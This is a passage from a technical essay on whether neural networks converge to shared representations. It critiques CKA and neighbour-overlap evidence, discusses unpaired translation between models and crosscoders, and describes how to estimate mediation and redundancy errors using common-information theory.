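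Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that this evidence is less independent than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of those the trees shared. The trees still shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but the paper did not establish a trend with model size.

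They also question the correction that removed the global trend. For a given pair of layers, the expected CKA after shuffling is

√(d_A d_B)/(m − 1),

where d_A and d_B are the effective dimensions of the layers and m is the number of items. If we search all layers, the threshold mostly reflects the layers with the largest effective dimensions, which may not be the ones with the best real match. For one family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, although the representations were the same. When Shi and colleagues prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had done and fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the correction did not reverse the trend. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

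CKA can also fall when two models agree on which of any two distances is larger. For example, squaring all the distances in one model preserves every item's neighbours but changes the ratios between distances. Shi and colleagues prove that in a simple model of contrastive learning, two common training objectives produce distances that differ in size but have the same order.

Even two runs with the same objective can learn different representations. In a linear autoencoder, we can apply an invertible matrix to the latents and undo it in the decoder without changing the output. Shi and colleagues prove that when the runs use idealized gradient descent from random starting points, their CKA stays below 1 however much data they use. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes this difference as the data grow. Their experiments confirmed the main predictions in these simple models,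 but results from other trained networks contradicted several.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. It also notes that the original link between performance and similarity was limited to neighbour overlap.

### Geometry is not information

An invertible change to a representation leaves mutual information and the errors of any Q unchanged, but it can greatly change CKA and neighbour overlap. For example, if we use a fixed, reversible table to give each item a new random position, all the information remains, but the neighbour overlap with another model drops to chance. CKA and neighbour overlap therefore measure how similarly two models organize information, which matters if another network has to read it with a simple decoder.

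Neighbour overlap is closest, among the notions in the earlier sections, to Gács and Körner's common information with some disagreement allowed. Each model produces its list of neighbours separately, and the score measures how closely the lists match. But the test compares only these lists, chosen in advance, instead of searching for the largest shared variable. It also doesn't test whether the shared neighbours explain the rest of the dependence between the models.

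CKA is a stricter test of geometry, since a score of 1 requires the same distances up to a common scale. It doesn't correspond to either classical notion of common information.

### Translating without pairs

Another way to look for shared structure is to translate one model's representations into another's. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which a linear map was enough to connect a vision model to a language model. They also cite a 2026 result in which a rotation, possibly with a reflection, connected separately trained models that handle both images and text.

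Some methods need no matched examples. A 2025 method by Jha and colleagues uses cycle consistency as its main constraint, which means that translating a representation into the other space and back should return the original. In the same year, Schnaus and colleagues matched images with text without any matched examples, using collections with 100 categories. Koepke and colleagues object that such translation and matching results come from restricted settings and do not scale to real collections of images and text.

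Unpaired data also cannot show how much two views share. In the noisy-bit example, each view alone looks like a fair coin, as it would if the two bits were independent. Copying the bit and swapping its values are both cycle consistent, whether or not the views are related. If both bits were 1 with probability 0.9, their frequencies would suggest which values to match, but the bits could still be independent. Methods that translate between views without paired data must rely on similarities in the overall shape of the two spaces, and checking their translations requires at least some matched pairs.

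Accurate translation in both directions on new pairs shows a very strong form of sharing. If the representations are discrete and each leaves little uncertainty about the other, either one can serve as Q with small errors. Mutual information and Wyner common information are then close, but rare mistakes can still reduce the exact common information to zero, as in the noisy bit. If both models read the same text, though, accurate translation may only mean that both kept most of it, so it would be more interesting to find that a simple translator was enough.

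### Shared features

Researchers also look for individual features that appear in several models. Koepke and colleagues mention a 2023 study of "Rosetta Neurons", units in different vision models that respond to similar visual concepts. Each model computes its own unit, so the units are again shared in Gács and Körner's sense, except that some disagreement is allowed.

A joint feature dictionary describes the activations of two models with one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a crosscoder, one such design, the encoder takes both models' activations as input and a separate decoder reconstructs the activations of each. This is closer to Wyner's approach, because a feature can depend on both models without being computable from either alone. But the match is loose, because the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparse features, not independence of the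 two models given the features. A feature that contributes to both reconstructions therefore may not be present in both models.

We could check whether trained networks share a feature by training a separate encoder for each network and comparing the encoders' predictions of the feature on new inputs. If the networks are deterministic and receive the same input, the result depends mainly on what the encoders can extract.

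### Measuring the two errors

To measure mediation and redundancy errors, we first need a specific Q and then a method for estimating each error. Usable information, CKA and neighbour overlap do not estimate either one.

Redundancy error is the easier of the two errors to measure. If an encoder produces Q from X, we can train a second encoder to predict the distribution of Q from Y. As shown above, the average divergence between the two encoders' distributions on new pairs estimates an upper limit on the stochastic redundancy error. A better second encoder lowers this limit. The deterministic error requires a discrete Q, since a continuous latent with added noise has no finite entropy in bits.

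To estimate the mediation error I(X;Y|Q), we can train one decoder to predict Y from Q and another to predict Y from Q and X, then compare their average errors on new data. The gap between these errors is a good estimate only if both decoders are close to the best possible. Weak decoders can make the gap too large or too small, so we can't tell from the gap alone whether Q explains all of the dependence between X and Y. For example, if Q is an encrypted copy of X, it explains all of the dependence, but the second decoder still does better because it can read X directly. If Y is an encrypted copy of X and Q is a constant, Q explains none of the dependence, but the second decoder does no better than the first.

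Computer-generated data avoid this difficulty because we know the distribution. In the scenes that Kleinman and colleagues used, we could make the second view show the wrong shape in a small fraction of pairs. The exact common information would lose the 2 bits about shape, and we could calculate the true trade-off between the errors for the factors that generated the scenes. We could then compare each autoencoder's latents with that trade-off and see how they change with λ.
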